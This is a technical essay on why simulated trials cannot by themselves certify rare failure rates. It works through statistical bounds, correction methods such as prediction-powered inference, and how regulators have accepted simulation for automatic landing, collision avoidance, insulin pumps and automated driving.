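A wrong simulated failure rate usually does little harm in a research study, because researchers can check a finding before anyone relies on it. Suppose pilots in a simulator miss three times as many hand-back tones when the radio is busy. In real flight the increase may only be twofold, but the designers still know that a busy radio makes pilots miss more tones, and can work on that. If the altitude function starts switching back and forth every few seconds in one simulated flight, engineers can recreate those conditions in an aircraft, and lose only a few days if it was a false alarm. If the switching happens again, the problem is real, however crude the simulator was.

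A certifier has to decide whether an event almost never happens. No flight test of practical length can confirm the event's rarity afterwards, so the simulation has to be accurate before the certifier relies on it.

Its errors also tend to favour the system. For example, a simulation that leaves out faulty headsets also leaves out the tones missed because of them. Some omissions make the function look worse than it is, such as leaving out the air traffic controller who warns a drifting pilot. But engineers investigate simulated failures, so they will probably find and correct that kind of omission. They are less likely to find an omission that hides a failure, because they have no failure to investigate.

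### The simulated rate plus the error

The real failure rate is the simulated rate plus the simulation error:

p(real) = p(simulated) + e

After n simulated flights without a failure, the rule of three puts p(simulated) below 3/n. More flights reduce that limit but don't change e. If comparisons with reality have shown only that e is at most 1 in 10,000, the limit on the real rate is 3/n + 1/10,000.

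| Simulated flights without a failure | Limit on the simulated rate | Limit on the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1.01 in 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1.001 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1.00001 in 10,000 |

If the requirement is 1 in 10 million, no number of simulated flights will be enough to show that the system meets it, because the upper limit on the real rate never falls below 1 in 10,000.

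Showing directly that e is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 real flights without a failure. But those flights already show that the real failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, so the simulation adds nothing. The same applies to any other tolerance. When failures occur, checking the simulated rate to within a factor of two takes at least eight failures, and a new system has no such record.

A flight-test programme is more likely to include 3,000 flights. If the function never fails in them, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 flights. A function that fails once in 10,000 flights has a 74 per cent chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10 million is almost certain to do so. The test therefore does little to distinguish the two functions, although the second fails a thousand times less often.

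Automated driving has the same problem. *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (Coley, Fulker and McConachie, 2019) cites a RAND Corporation estimate that cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate, to within 20 per cent, a fatality rate equal to that of human drivers, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By February 2019 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, claimed more than 10 million miles on American roads and more than 7 billion in simulation. Ten million real miles without a death would only show that the rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. The simulated miles can lower that limit only to the extent that the simulator has been validated. The paper describes both kinds of mileage as primarily a way to develop the technology.

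This argument assumes that the certifier needs an absolute failure rate and that engineers check the simulation by comparing failure rates. Several approaches avoid one of these assumptions.

### Pessimistic simulations

The certifier does not need to know the size of e if she knows it isn't positive. If the simulated conditions are at least as bad as the real ones, the real failure rate is no higher than the simulated rate.

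White applied this argument to turbulence, making it increasingly severe and reasoning that a separation algorithm that works in those conditions will also work in real disturbances. The standard deviation of the aircraft's position error rose from about 0.03 nautical miles with no turbulence to about 0.7 in one of the harsher settings. Even so, the average closest approach between the two aircraft was 11.2 nautical miles in the mildest turbulence and 10.1 in the harshest, both above the limit of 5.

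That is good evidence that turbulence of this kind would not make the manoeuvre fail, but it does not cover other dangers. For example, White's simulation assumes that both aircraft's positions are always known exactly, whereas a navigation error of 7 miles could use up the whole margin even in calm air.

Testers also have to know which conditions are worse, and they can easily get this wrong with adaptive automation. The single-threshold version of the altitude function hands altitude back most often at a moderate workload, though testers might assume that a very busy pilot is the worst case.

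A pessimistic assumption about the pilot's response is safer, for example that she misses every tone that sounds while she is talking. Nobody then has to measure how well she hears. But if the function hands back control of altitude while she is talking on one flight in 1,000, the simulated failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, and the function fails its requirement. The designers could block hand-backs whenever she is transmitting. If the block works, the pessimistic assumption would no longer raise the simulated failure rate.

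### Comparing two designs

An error that affects two designs equally may not affect the comparison between them. Suppose design A hands control of altitude back to the pilot twice per flight and design B does so four times, with a tone each time. The simulated pilot misses 5 per cent of tones and real pilots miss 10 per cent. In 100 flights, the simulation predicts 10 missed tones for A and 20 for B, while the real numbers are 20 and 40. Both predictions are half the real number, but the simulation correctly shows that pilots miss twice as many tones with B as with A.

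Comparisons can also need fewer trials. When White compared his turbulence settings, he ran a million trials for each instead of 370 million and used 99 per cent confidence, because he had no regulatory requirement to meet. He used the same million encounters for every setting so that differences between encounters would largely cancel. If the results for two designs have a correlation of 0.9 across shared encounters, estimating the difference between them takes a tenth as many trials as with separate encounters.

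Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, cite several robotics studies in which simulated rankings agreed well with real performance. They add that simulation alone still can't support rigorous conclusions about real performance, because of the gap between simulation and reality.

The errors do not cancel if they affect the two designs differently. If design B replaces the tone with a vibrating control column, an error in the simulated pilot's hearing affects only A. Similarly, in one encounter simulated by Stroeve and colleagues, the newer collision avoidance system kept aircraft further apart on average but had more near-collisions once some pilots ignored its advisories. A simulation without such pilots would have favoured the wrong system for that encounter.

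A certifier can use a comparison if one of the designs already has a long record in service. If an older version has flown 30 million times without a failure, and the new one does no worse in a simulation whose errors affect both equally, the certifier can reasonably argue that the new version's failure rate is near 1 in 10 million. The altitude function has no older version, so a certifier can't use this argument for it.

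### Validating the parts

Engineers can also measure the steps that lead to a failure instead of the overall failure rate. Suppose there are three:

- The function hands back altitude while the pilot is talking, on 1 flight in 100.
- She misses the tone in 1 in 100 of those cases.
- She then fails to notice the altitude for half a minute in 1 in 100 of the cases where she missed the tone.

Together, these shares give one unnoticed hand-back in a million flights. Measuring each share to within 20 per cent takes about 9,600 trials, or about 29,000 for all three, if testers set up the second and third situations deliberately. If all three estimates are 20 per cent too low, the true rate is about twice the calculated one. The 29,000 trials can therefore support a claim of around one in a million, whereas 29,000 complete flights without a failure would support only about one in 10,000.

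This does get past the limit in the table, but only if the failure can't happen any other way. If a headset fault causes an unnoticed hand-back on one flight in 50,000, the true rate is about 20 times the calculated one, and the fault might never show up in the 29,000 trials.

For software, engineers can sometimes replace sampling with proof. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) propose testing each software module with a "complete" set of tests, which every correct program passes and every faulty one fails at least once. This guarantee depends on assumptions, such as a maximum number of internal states, that engineers can check in the source code. To build the set, engineers group inputs that the software should treat alike, reduce the module to a finite state machine (a list of states and the rules for moving between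 them), generate a complete set of tests for it, and translate them back into real inputs.

One example is a controller for a driverless freight train. Each of its three position sensors reports a location and a confidence between 0 and 1. The controller adds a fourth estimate of its own, averages all four weighted by confidence, and slows the train if the average confidence falls below 0.9. Complete tests could prove that the software follows these rules, but not that the sensors' reported confidence is justified. If all the sensors report high confidence in locations that are 100 metres off, correct software will stop the train in the wrong place.

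Eder and colleagues therefore combine module tests with tests of the whole system, some of them on the real equipment in its real surroundings. They say simulated tests can count towards certification only if someone justifies treating the simulation as a sufficiently trustworthy replica.

Coley and colleagues also recommend certifying components first and the whole system last. A detailed simulation is used to certify a sensor, and a simplified model of that sensor is then used in the simulation of the complete vehicle. They want regulators to accredit the simulation tools, which would include showing a "suitable, statistically significant correlation" between simulated and real results. A statistically significant correlation can still be weak. With 1,000 pairs of results, a correlation of 0.07 is significant, although the simulation then explains only half a per cent of the variation in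 the real results. Even a perfect correlation would not be enough on its own, because a simulation that always gives half the real value correlates perfectly with the real results.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A small number of real trials can correct the results of many simulated ones. Suppose testers play 200 tones to real pilots, recreate each of those 200 situations in simulation, and simulate 10,000 other situations from the same mix. The real pilots miss 16 of the 200 tones (8 per cent). The simulated pilot misses 12 of the same 200 (6 per cent) and 5 per cent of the tones in the other 10,000 situations.

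In the matched situations, the real share is 2 percentage points above the simulated one. Adding this difference to the 5 per cent gives an estimate of 7 per cent. This is lower than the 8 per cent from the real tones alone because, judging by the simulation, those 200 situations were slightly harder than usual.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. A more general version, known as control variates, multiplies the simulated results by a number β, which is small when the simulation is a poor guide. With n matched pairs of real results F and simulated results G, and k further simulated results G′, the estimate is

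(1/n) × Σ(F − βG) + (β/k) × ΣG′

For a fixed β, this estimate is right on average even if the simulation is badly wrong, because the simulation's average error enters both terms and cancels. But the real and simulated trials must come from the same mix of conditions as real service. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that data collection often favours interesting or dangerous situations instead.

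They show that with the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results in the matched pairs. Real trials alone have a variance of Var(F)/n. With unlimited simulation, k/(k + n) approaches 1, so the number of real trials needed falls to a share of 1 − ρ².

| Correlation | Real trials needed, compared with real trials alone |
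|---|---|
| 0.07 | 99.5% |
| 0.6 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.995 | 1% |

The saving therefore depends mainly on how well the simulation predicts individual results, and extra simulated trials cannot make up for a low correlation.

### When the method saves real trials

Luo and colleagues reported the largest reduction in the number of real drives needed when they used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They were estimating the average distance between a car and the nearest other vehicle at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 real drives combined with 781 simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives would have alone.

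The method barely helped with a four-legged robot that had to move at a commanded speed. The correlation was 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs to 200 matched pairs reduced the variance by 0.3 per cent. A neural network trained to correct the simulated results raised the correlation to about 0.6, but training it used 40 or 50 of the real runs, so the variance fell by only about 6 per cent. Luo and colleagues say matching this without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests. That seems too high, since about 6 per cent more tests would reduce the variance by the same amount.

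Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 matched trials. When the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, they needed just over 25 per cent fewer real trials, and at 0.59 just over 20 per cent fewer. With easier starting positions the correlation was about zero, and they saved no trials. These savings are smaller than the formula predicts, partly because their method guarantees its confidence level even for small samples. They also tried adding up to 50,000 simulated trials, but their main method reached its limit within 5,000, after which the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials.

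*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that does not need matched pairs. It trains a neural network on whatever related data are available, such as simulations, earlier software versions or drives in another region. The network predicts the result of a real trial, and a separate set of real trials corrects its average error. The method reduced the variance by up to 38.4 per cent, but the correction still has to come from real trials of the current system in the conditions where it will operate.

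Combining real and simulated trials can also make an estimate worse, because testers have to estimate β from the same few real trials. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, with normally distributed data and unlimited simulation, combining them improves the estimate only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of real trials. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 real trials and 0.07 for 200, so the correlation for the four-legged robot was almost exactly at the threshold.

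The confidence intervals are a bigger concern for certifiers because they can be too narrow. In an experiment with protein data, Mani and colleagues found that, with 20 real results, intervals from a common version of the method contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time, less often than intervals from the real results alone. Splitting the data and using one half to set β for the other largely fixes this but requires a somewhat higher correlation.

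### Why it does not help with rare failures

All these results concern averages of fairly common outcomes. Suppose instead that there are no unnoticed hand-backs in 3,000 real flights or in the 3,000 matching simulated flights. Every difference between the pairs is zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is the simulated failure rate.

The certifier wants to know how often the real system fails when the simulation doesn't. If that rate is m, the real failure rate can't be higher than the simulated rate plus m. If n matched flights contain no missed failure, m is below 3/n with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Showing that m is below 1 in 10 million therefore takes 30 million matched flights, as many real flights as the certifier would need without any simulation. Testers also can't estimate the correlation between simulated and real failures without observing some failures.

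Luo and colleagues say that their method covers only average performance and that measuring rare, extreme results is a separate and critical task. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) argue more broadly that existing methods do not turn abundant simulation into proportional gains in knowledge about the real world. They propose using simulations to decide how much weight to give each real trial. The weighted average is more accurate than a plain one only if the weights reduce variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. This does not solve the certifier's problem, because if 3,000 real flights produce no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero however the flights are weighted.

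These methods are more useful for measuring the parts of a rare failure than the failure itself. Real pilots miss tones often enough that data from 200 real tones can correct a simulation's estimate of the share missed. The corrected share can then be used to calculate the probability of the rare failure.

### How much evidence a simulation needs

A simulation can be trustworthy enough for one decision but not for another. Under ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices, how thoroughly a model is checked therefore depends on how it will be used. Developers first state the question they want to answer and exactly how the model will help answer it. They then assess how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Together these two factors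 make up the model risk, and a higher risk calls for more rigorous verification, validation and uncertainty analysis.

NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, likewise takes into account how much the results influence a decision and the consequences if that decision is wrong. It also provides a scale from 0 to 4 for rating credibility separately on several factors, including verification, validation and the quality of the input data. Separate ratings make poor data harder to overlook when the code is excellent.

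Here is how this approach might apply to the altitude function.

| | Research study | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do pilots hold altitude better with the function? | Are there fewer than one unnoticed hand-back in a million flights? |
| Influence of the simulation | Moderate, because flight tests will follow | High, because it supplies nearly all the evidence on rarity |
| Harm if the answer is wrong | Wasted design work | A possible collision |
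| Reasonable evidence | Pilots find the simulator realistic, and workload roughly matches that in flight | Measured rates for each step towards the failure, tests of how the parts interact, a stated limit on the simulation error |

A simulator that is good enough for the first column may have no measured rate of missed tones, because the research didn't need one. It would be a mistake to reuse that simulator for the approval just because it has already been "validated".

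The certifier can use this approach to decide how much evidence to ask for, but the approach does not supply that evidence. If the requirement is 1 in 1,000,000 and the evidence supports only 1 in 10,000, she can reject the function or ask for a design that relies less on the simulation.

For example, the manufacturer could add a separate alarm that sounds when the aircraft drifts from its altitude. If the alarm prevents harm in 99 of every 100 unnoticed hand-backs, these hand-backs can occur on 1 flight in 10,000 and dangerous ones will still occur on only 1 in a million. Testers could check the alarm by staging an unnoticed hand-back for each of about 300 crews. If every crew responds to the alarm in time, the rule of three puts the alarm's failure rate below about 1 per cent. The staged cases would have to resemble the real ones, though, because a pilot who has missed one sound may be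 too busy to notice another.

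## Where have certifiers accepted simulated evidence, and on what conditions?

Airliners can land themselves in thick fog, and much of the evidence that they do so safely comes from simulation. Regulators have also accepted simulated evidence for collision avoidance systems, insulin pumps, driverless vehicles and cockpit displays. The claims this evidence supports differ a lot in strength. For landing, the simulation helps show that a dangerous event happens less than once in a million landings, whereas for insulin pumps it only has to show that a trial in people is reasonable.

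### Automatic landing

An automatic landing system follows a radio beam towards the runway, raises the nose just before touchdown and lands the aircraft near the centreline. American applicants can follow the FAA's advisory circular *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (May 2026), which is not legally binding but describes a way of showing compliance that the agency accepts. The European counterpart is EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022). Both set limits on how often a landing may go wrong, and the table gives EASA's limits.

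| Event | Limit on average | Limit with one variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 metres past the runway threshold | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in a million (beyond 823 metres) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 metres) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load on the structure above its limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
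| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

The middle column applies when wind, weight, flap setting and the other variables all vary as they would in service. The last column applies when the applicant holds one variable at its worst value and lets the others vary, with a separate rule for wind. The FAA has the same average limits.

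The last column partly addresses bad conditions that an average would hide. With twelve variables, this requires one or two dozen extra sets of simulated landings, one for each extreme, whereas testing every combination of three levels per variable would require 531,441 sets. Two bad values still occur together only as often as chance produces them.

The FAA also doesn't let applicants reduce the failure rate to account for how seldom the system is used. If airlines use it on only one landing in a hundred, the applicant can't divide the rate by a hundred. With satellite-based guidance, the probability of most of the landing errors in the table has to stay below 1 in 100,000 even when the guidance has an undetected fault, however rare such faults are.

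Both authorities publish wind and turbulence models that applicants can use. An applicant to the FAA may use a different wind model only if the agency accepts it, so a manufacturer can't simply choose mild weather.

To validate the simulation, the applicant lands an instrumented aircraft and compares its recorded path, speed and touchdown point with the simulated ones. According to EASA, applicants have typically flown about 100 landings. If all 100 go well, the upper bound on the rate of bad landings is still 3 per cent by the rule of three, which is 30,000 times the limit of one in a million.

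The 100 landings are much more informative if engineers measure where the aircraft touches down. Suppose the touchdown points follow a normal distribution centred halfway between 60 and 823 metres, so that each limit is about 380 metres from the average. The chance of landing beyond a given limit is one in a million when that limit is 4.75 standard deviations from the average, so the system meets both limits if the standard deviation is no more than about 80 metres. A hundred landings are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 7 per cent.

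This is still an extrapolation. If the true standard deviation were 7 per cent above 80 metres, the aircraft would touch down too early about 4.5 times in a million landings instead of once. Rare gusts, for example, may also produce more extreme touchdown points than a normal distribution predicts. The simulation has to produce those cases, and the real landings are mostly a check that it gets the ordinary ones right.

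EASA doesn't set a number of simulated landings. Showing that a system meets the wing-tip limit by counting failures alone would take 30 million landings without a failure. A fast simulation could run that many because no pilot takes part.

Flight tests are supposed to reach the strongest steady winds used in the simulation, typically a headwind of at least 25 knots, a crosswind of 15 and a tailwind of 10. Because test crews cannot choose the weather, both authorities may accept four landings in at least 80 per cent of the intended wind, which means 12 knots for a crosswind limit of 15. In that case, EASA also wants evidence that the system had margin left in those landings and still has some in simulation at the full limit.

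For high airports, where the air is thinner, the authorities state how far a simulation may go beyond the flight tests.

| Elevation of the test airport (feet) | Highest elevation the applicant may claim (feet) | Added by simulation (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 11,000 | 11,000 | 0 |

The applicant makes 10 to 15 landings at the test airport, then simulates landings at a higher elevation in temperatures up to 40°C above standard. Few rules define a domain of validity this precisely. The authorities trust the simulation less as the air gets thinner, and at 11,000 feet they give it no credit.

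Approval also requires test pilots to show that a landing is safe when the approach is 5 knots too slow or 10 knots too fast. Approval for landing with a failed engine typically requires another 10 to 15 real landings, or a new statistical analysis if the aircraft's configuration changes much. For systems that can finish a landing after one failure, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) requires the total loss of the system close to the ground to be extremely remote. The approved flight manual lists the wind values on which the statistics are based. An airline needs separate permission to use the system in fog.

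### Collision avoidance

Simulations of collision avoidance systems usually compare one system with another. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, written for EASA, compares an updated version of ACAS Xa with version 7.1 of TCAS II. Airlines have used TCAS II for decades, so EASA can judge ACAS Xa against a known system.

The report's simulations need realistic encounters between aircraft. Very few radar recordings contain a near-collision, so engineers build an encounter model rather than replay the recordings. The model generates new encounters with the same statistics as real ones.

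Kochenderfer (2008) describes how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did this for American airspace. The team extracted encounters from radar data and recorded features such as each aircraft's vertical rate and turn rate. They fitted a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of probabilities for how each feature changes from one moment to the next, given the current values of related features. For example, an aircraft that is descending quickly will probably still be descending a second later, and may also be turning. The team used the data to choose which features depend on each other. To generate an encounter, the computer randomly draws a starting situation, then the changes at each step.

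The European report uses the encounter model documented in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Revised Encounter Model for Europe (CREME)* (2022). (SESAR is the European programme for modernising air traffic management.) The model draws on more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from 2015 to 2018. The encounters it generated for the ACAS Xa comparison represent about 30 billion flight hours.

There are therefore about 2,500 simulated hours for each recorded hour. An encounter type that never occurred in 12 million recorded hours could still occur as often as once in four million hours. At that rate, it would appear about 7,500 times in 30 billion real hours, but the model may never generate it. The 30 billion simulated hours give a very precise comparison for the kinds of traffic in the radar data, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

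Besides encounters, the European framework includes models of altimeter error and two models of the pilot, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019). In one, pilots respond to advisories as the system expects, and in the other they respond in the wider range of ways seen in practice. Existing validation methods still include only part of the uncertainty in sensors and pilots, as Stroeve and colleagues point out, and the omitted part can change which of two systems looks better.

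*A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) reports that the FAA requires rigorous safety studies before anyone deploys a collision avoidance system, and that these studies use simulated encounters in addition to flight tests and demonstrations.

### Detect-and-avoid for unmanned aircraft

An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board to look out for traffic, so a detect-and-avoid system tracks other aircraft with sensors and shows the remote pilot which headings would keep a safe distance from them (staying "well clear"). Before an American standards committee published its first performance standards for such systems, NASA simulated one that only just met them (Ghatas, Jack and colleagues, 2017, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Minimum Operational Performance Standards End-to-End Verification and Validation*). The claim was that such a system performs acceptably,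 with no target failure rate.

The simulation connected the actual avoidance software to models of the aircraft, three sensors, the tracking software and a pilot. The simulated pilot always waited 5 seconds after an alert and 11 more to talk to air traffic control, unless the alert became urgent, and then took 3 seconds to enter a new heading.

NASA started with 250 encounters. Lincoln Laboratory supplied 180 of them, representing American airspace. The other 70 came from past mid-air collisions, flight tests and cases designed to be difficult. The team ran each encounter once with perfect sensor data, 50 times with sensor errors, and 50 times with a method that compensates for those errors. The encounters in the final results account for about 60,000 runs across the three sensors. These runs amount to far fewer than 60,000 independent trials, because every run of an encounter had the same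 starting geometry.

Ghatas and colleagues rated each loss of safe distance from 0 per cent (none) to 100 per cent (a collision). Fewer than 1.5 per cent of encounters scored above 50 per cent, and they concluded that the system performed acceptably with few limitations.

The totals behind that percentage exclude encounters that no system could have avoided and those outside a sensor's field of view or its stated operating assumptions. For radar, this left only 134 of the 250. The exclusions are reasonable for testing whether a sensor works as specified, but an unmanned aircraft in service will meet some of the excluded situations.

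*The Effects of Severity of Losses of Well Clear*, by Ghatas, Tsakpinis and colleagues, also reports worse-than-average results for encounters in which the other aircraft suddenly manoeuvres. Even with the best sensor, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, the simulated aircraft stayed well clear in only 12 per cent of these runs, or 32 per cent with compensation for sensor errors. Perfect data raised the 12 per cent figure only to 13 per cent.

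Poor data mattered more for radar in encounters based on controlled traffic. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Detect and Avoid System*, by Ghatas, Jack and colleagues, reports a missed alert at the middle, "corrective" level in 13 per cent of runs with perfect data and 54 per cent of runs with sensor errors.

The NASA team also examined the worst runs, which showed faults in the simulation as well as in the system. In one head-on encounter, the aircraft stayed more than 8,000 feet apart with perfect data, but came within 237 feet of each other in one run with noisy data. The error compensation surrounds the other aircraft with imaginary copies, and the software had found an apparently safe gap between them. The simulated pilot then changed heading seven times and twice reversed direction completely, where a human would more likely have continued the first turn. Engineers can fix the gap problem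 in the software, but the simulated pilot's reversals made the system look worse than it was.

The study supported a standard rather than the certification of a product. The committee planned to publish the 70 difficult encounters alongside the standard so that manufacturers could test their own systems on them.

The avoidance software in the study keeps no memory, so the same positions and speeds always produce the same advice. NASA had also proved mathematically that the software's logic meets the stated requirements. Neither this repeatability nor the proof would be possible in the same form for the learning version of the altitude function, because its response depends on earlier flights.

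### Automated insulin delivery

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-dosing programs. These programs adjust the dose every few minutes for people with type 1 diabetes who wear a glucose sensor and a pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, and developers used to test the programs on animals before trying them in people.

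A good result in the simulator supports only the claim that the program is safe enough to try in people under medical supervision. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes 300 simulated people, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. Their characteristics come from real people's data and cover the observed range of how the body handles glucose and insulin. The simulator also includes the errors of particular sensors and the way particular pumps deliver insulin. To validate it, the researchers compared simulated changes in glucose after meals with those in real people.

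A computer can run each simulated person through thousands of days, but there are still only 300 people. If one patient in 1,000 reacts to insulin in an unusual and dangerous way, a random group of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of containing no such patient, however many days are simulated.

The agency still required human trials. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of 168 people, 112 of whom used an automated system based on the University of Virginia's work. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar. By the rule of three, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 2.7 per cent of users would have one within six months.

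An aviation authority would consider that limit very weak. It is more reasonable for insulin, because the usual treatment also carries a risk of low blood sugar and the trial compared the automated system with it directly. An automated system can be worth approving even if it sometimes fails, provided patients do better with it than without it.

### Automated driving

A driverless vehicle has a much broader task than a landing system. European Union Regulation 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, sets out how an authority can approve fully automated vehicles, at first only in small production series. It lets manufacturers use simulation as part of the evidence if they show that the simulation is credible.

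The credibility assessment covers five properties: what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions it will drive in. Manufacturers have to document the simulation's limits, compare it with physical tests, and describe how they manage the software and who runs it. The assessment is close to the risk-based approach in the medical and NASA standards, and it gives the process as much weight as the results.

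The regulation does not set a number of simulated trials that would be enough for approval, but it does give an indicative target of one death in 10 million hours of operation. Showing directly that a vehicle meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at an average of 50 km/h, so the evidence has to come from the simulation, the safety analysis and experience with other vehicles.

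The authority still requires physical tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and incident reports once the vehicles are in service. These reports matter more for road vehicles than for landing systems, because nobody can list every situation a vehicle will meet on the road.

The United Nations rules are at an earlier stage. A UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it for a vote planned for June. Governments that belong to the main UN vehicle agreement then have six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before December 2026 even if the vote took place as planned. The draft combines an audit, simulated and physical tests, and monitoring in service, much like the EU rules.

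### Piloted simulators

In 1994 AGARD noted that authorities had little guidance on validating the piloted simulators used for clearance, but there is now quite a lot for low-visibility landing.

A head-up display shows landing guidance on a glass screen in front of the pilot, who flies the aircraft by hand. The FAA holds these landings to the same limits as automatic ones, including the one-in-a-million limits. For a new type of installation, it typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones.

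A thousand simulated landings without a failure put the failure rate below 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the limit. As with automatic landing, the evidence has to come from measurements of where and how hard the aircraft lands, extrapolated to rare cases. Pilots make this extrapolation harder to trust, because a confused pilot may do something far outside the usual range.

EASA accepts another method when wind is the main difficulty. Pilots fly 80 simulated approaches at the wind limit, with the wind coming from eight directions, and may abandon no more than 20 per cent of them. Some abandoned approaches are acceptable because climbing away is usually safe. Passing this test shows that the system is usable in the worst permitted wind, but 80 approaches provide very little evidence about rare failures.

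Under the FAA's conditions, a simulator approved for training may not be good enough for certification, which needs accurate modelling of things such as the air cushion near the ground, the forces on the controls and delays in the view. Engineers can check the modelling by comparing simulated and real flights moment by moment, and by comparing the spread of touchdown points.

The agency also sets conditions on the pilots, who should vary in experience and have no special preparation that airline pilots would lack. Failures should surprise them, and they should get a break after about ten approaches. A trial of the altitude function would need similar rules, because pilots who expect a hand-back tone are more likely to notice it.

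### What the cases have in common

The altitude function is in the last two rows of the table for comparison.

| Case | Narrow task | Well-understood physics | Plentiful real data | Fixed behaviour | Real tests alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 100 landings |
| Collision avoidance | Yes | Yes, except for pilots | For encounters | Yes | Flight tests |
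| Detect-and-avoid | Yes | Yes, except for pilots | For encounters | Yes | Flight tests |
| Insulin delivery | Yes | Partly | Some | Not always | Human trials |
| Automated driving | No | Partly | For ordinary driving | Usually, between updates | Track and road tests |
| Head-up display | Yes | Real pilots fly the simulator | Yes | Yes, except for pilots | About 100 landings |
| Altitude function, fixed threshold | Yes | Aircraft yes, pilot no | No | Yes, except for pilots | Possible |
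| Altitude function, learning version | Yes | Aircraft yes, pilot no | No | No | Possible, but they go out of date |

Automatic landing has all five features, and simulation supports a stronger claim about an absolute failure rate there than in the other cases. Where a feature is missing, authorities have generally accepted a weaker claim or asked for more evidence of another kind. For example, nobody can model a patient as reliably as an aircraft, so a simulated trial only allows a program to move on to a human trial.

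The altitude function has a narrow task and can be tested in real conditions alongside the simulation, but it lacks plentiful real data because nobody has flown with it. Data from other cockpits can show how often pilots miss tones, but not how they behave after months with this function.

It also lacks a well-understood model of the part that fails. The landing simulation depends mostly on aerodynamics, which flight tests can check, whereas the altitude function's dangerous failure depends on a pilot's attention. For head-up displays, the authorities handle this by using real pilots, which limits the number of trials to about a thousand. That would be too few for a requirement of one in a million unless engineers could extrapolate from a continuous measure such as touchdown distance. The pilot's response time to the tone might serve, but a pilot who never hears the tone has no response time,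 so extrapolating from the pilots who do hear it could miss the failure entirely.

Collision avoidance is the best precedent for using a simulated pilot in a very large number of trials. The precedent is only partial, because the European comparison is between a new system and an established one that pilots use in a similar way, while the altitude function has no predecessor to compare it with.

The most serious gap for the learning version is that its behaviour isn't fixed. A hundred real landings can support an automatic landing system for years because its software stays the same, but flights with the learning function support only the thresholds it had on those flights. A certifier could apply the idea behind the elevation table. If crews had flown with thresholds from 65 to 75, she might accept simulated results for thresholds from 60 to 80, but not outside that range. She would first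 need evidence that pilots behave similarly across the range, as the authorities already had for aircraft in thin air.

Regulators do not always require fixed behaviour. In 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the Omnipod 5 insulin pump, which updates its estimate of the user's daily insulin needs each time the user changes the disposable pump, about every three days. The evidence for clearance included trials in which people used the system while it adapted. Similar trials could work for the altitude function's common effects, such as its effect on workload, but not for its rare failures.

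These cases can't show which features are essential, because in all of them authorities accepted simulation or set up rules for accepting it. A fair test would also include rejected applications, which manufacturers rarely publish. In landing, the five features also occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Automated driving may eventually provide better evidence, because it lacks several of these features and the EU requires manufacturers to report what happens on the road.
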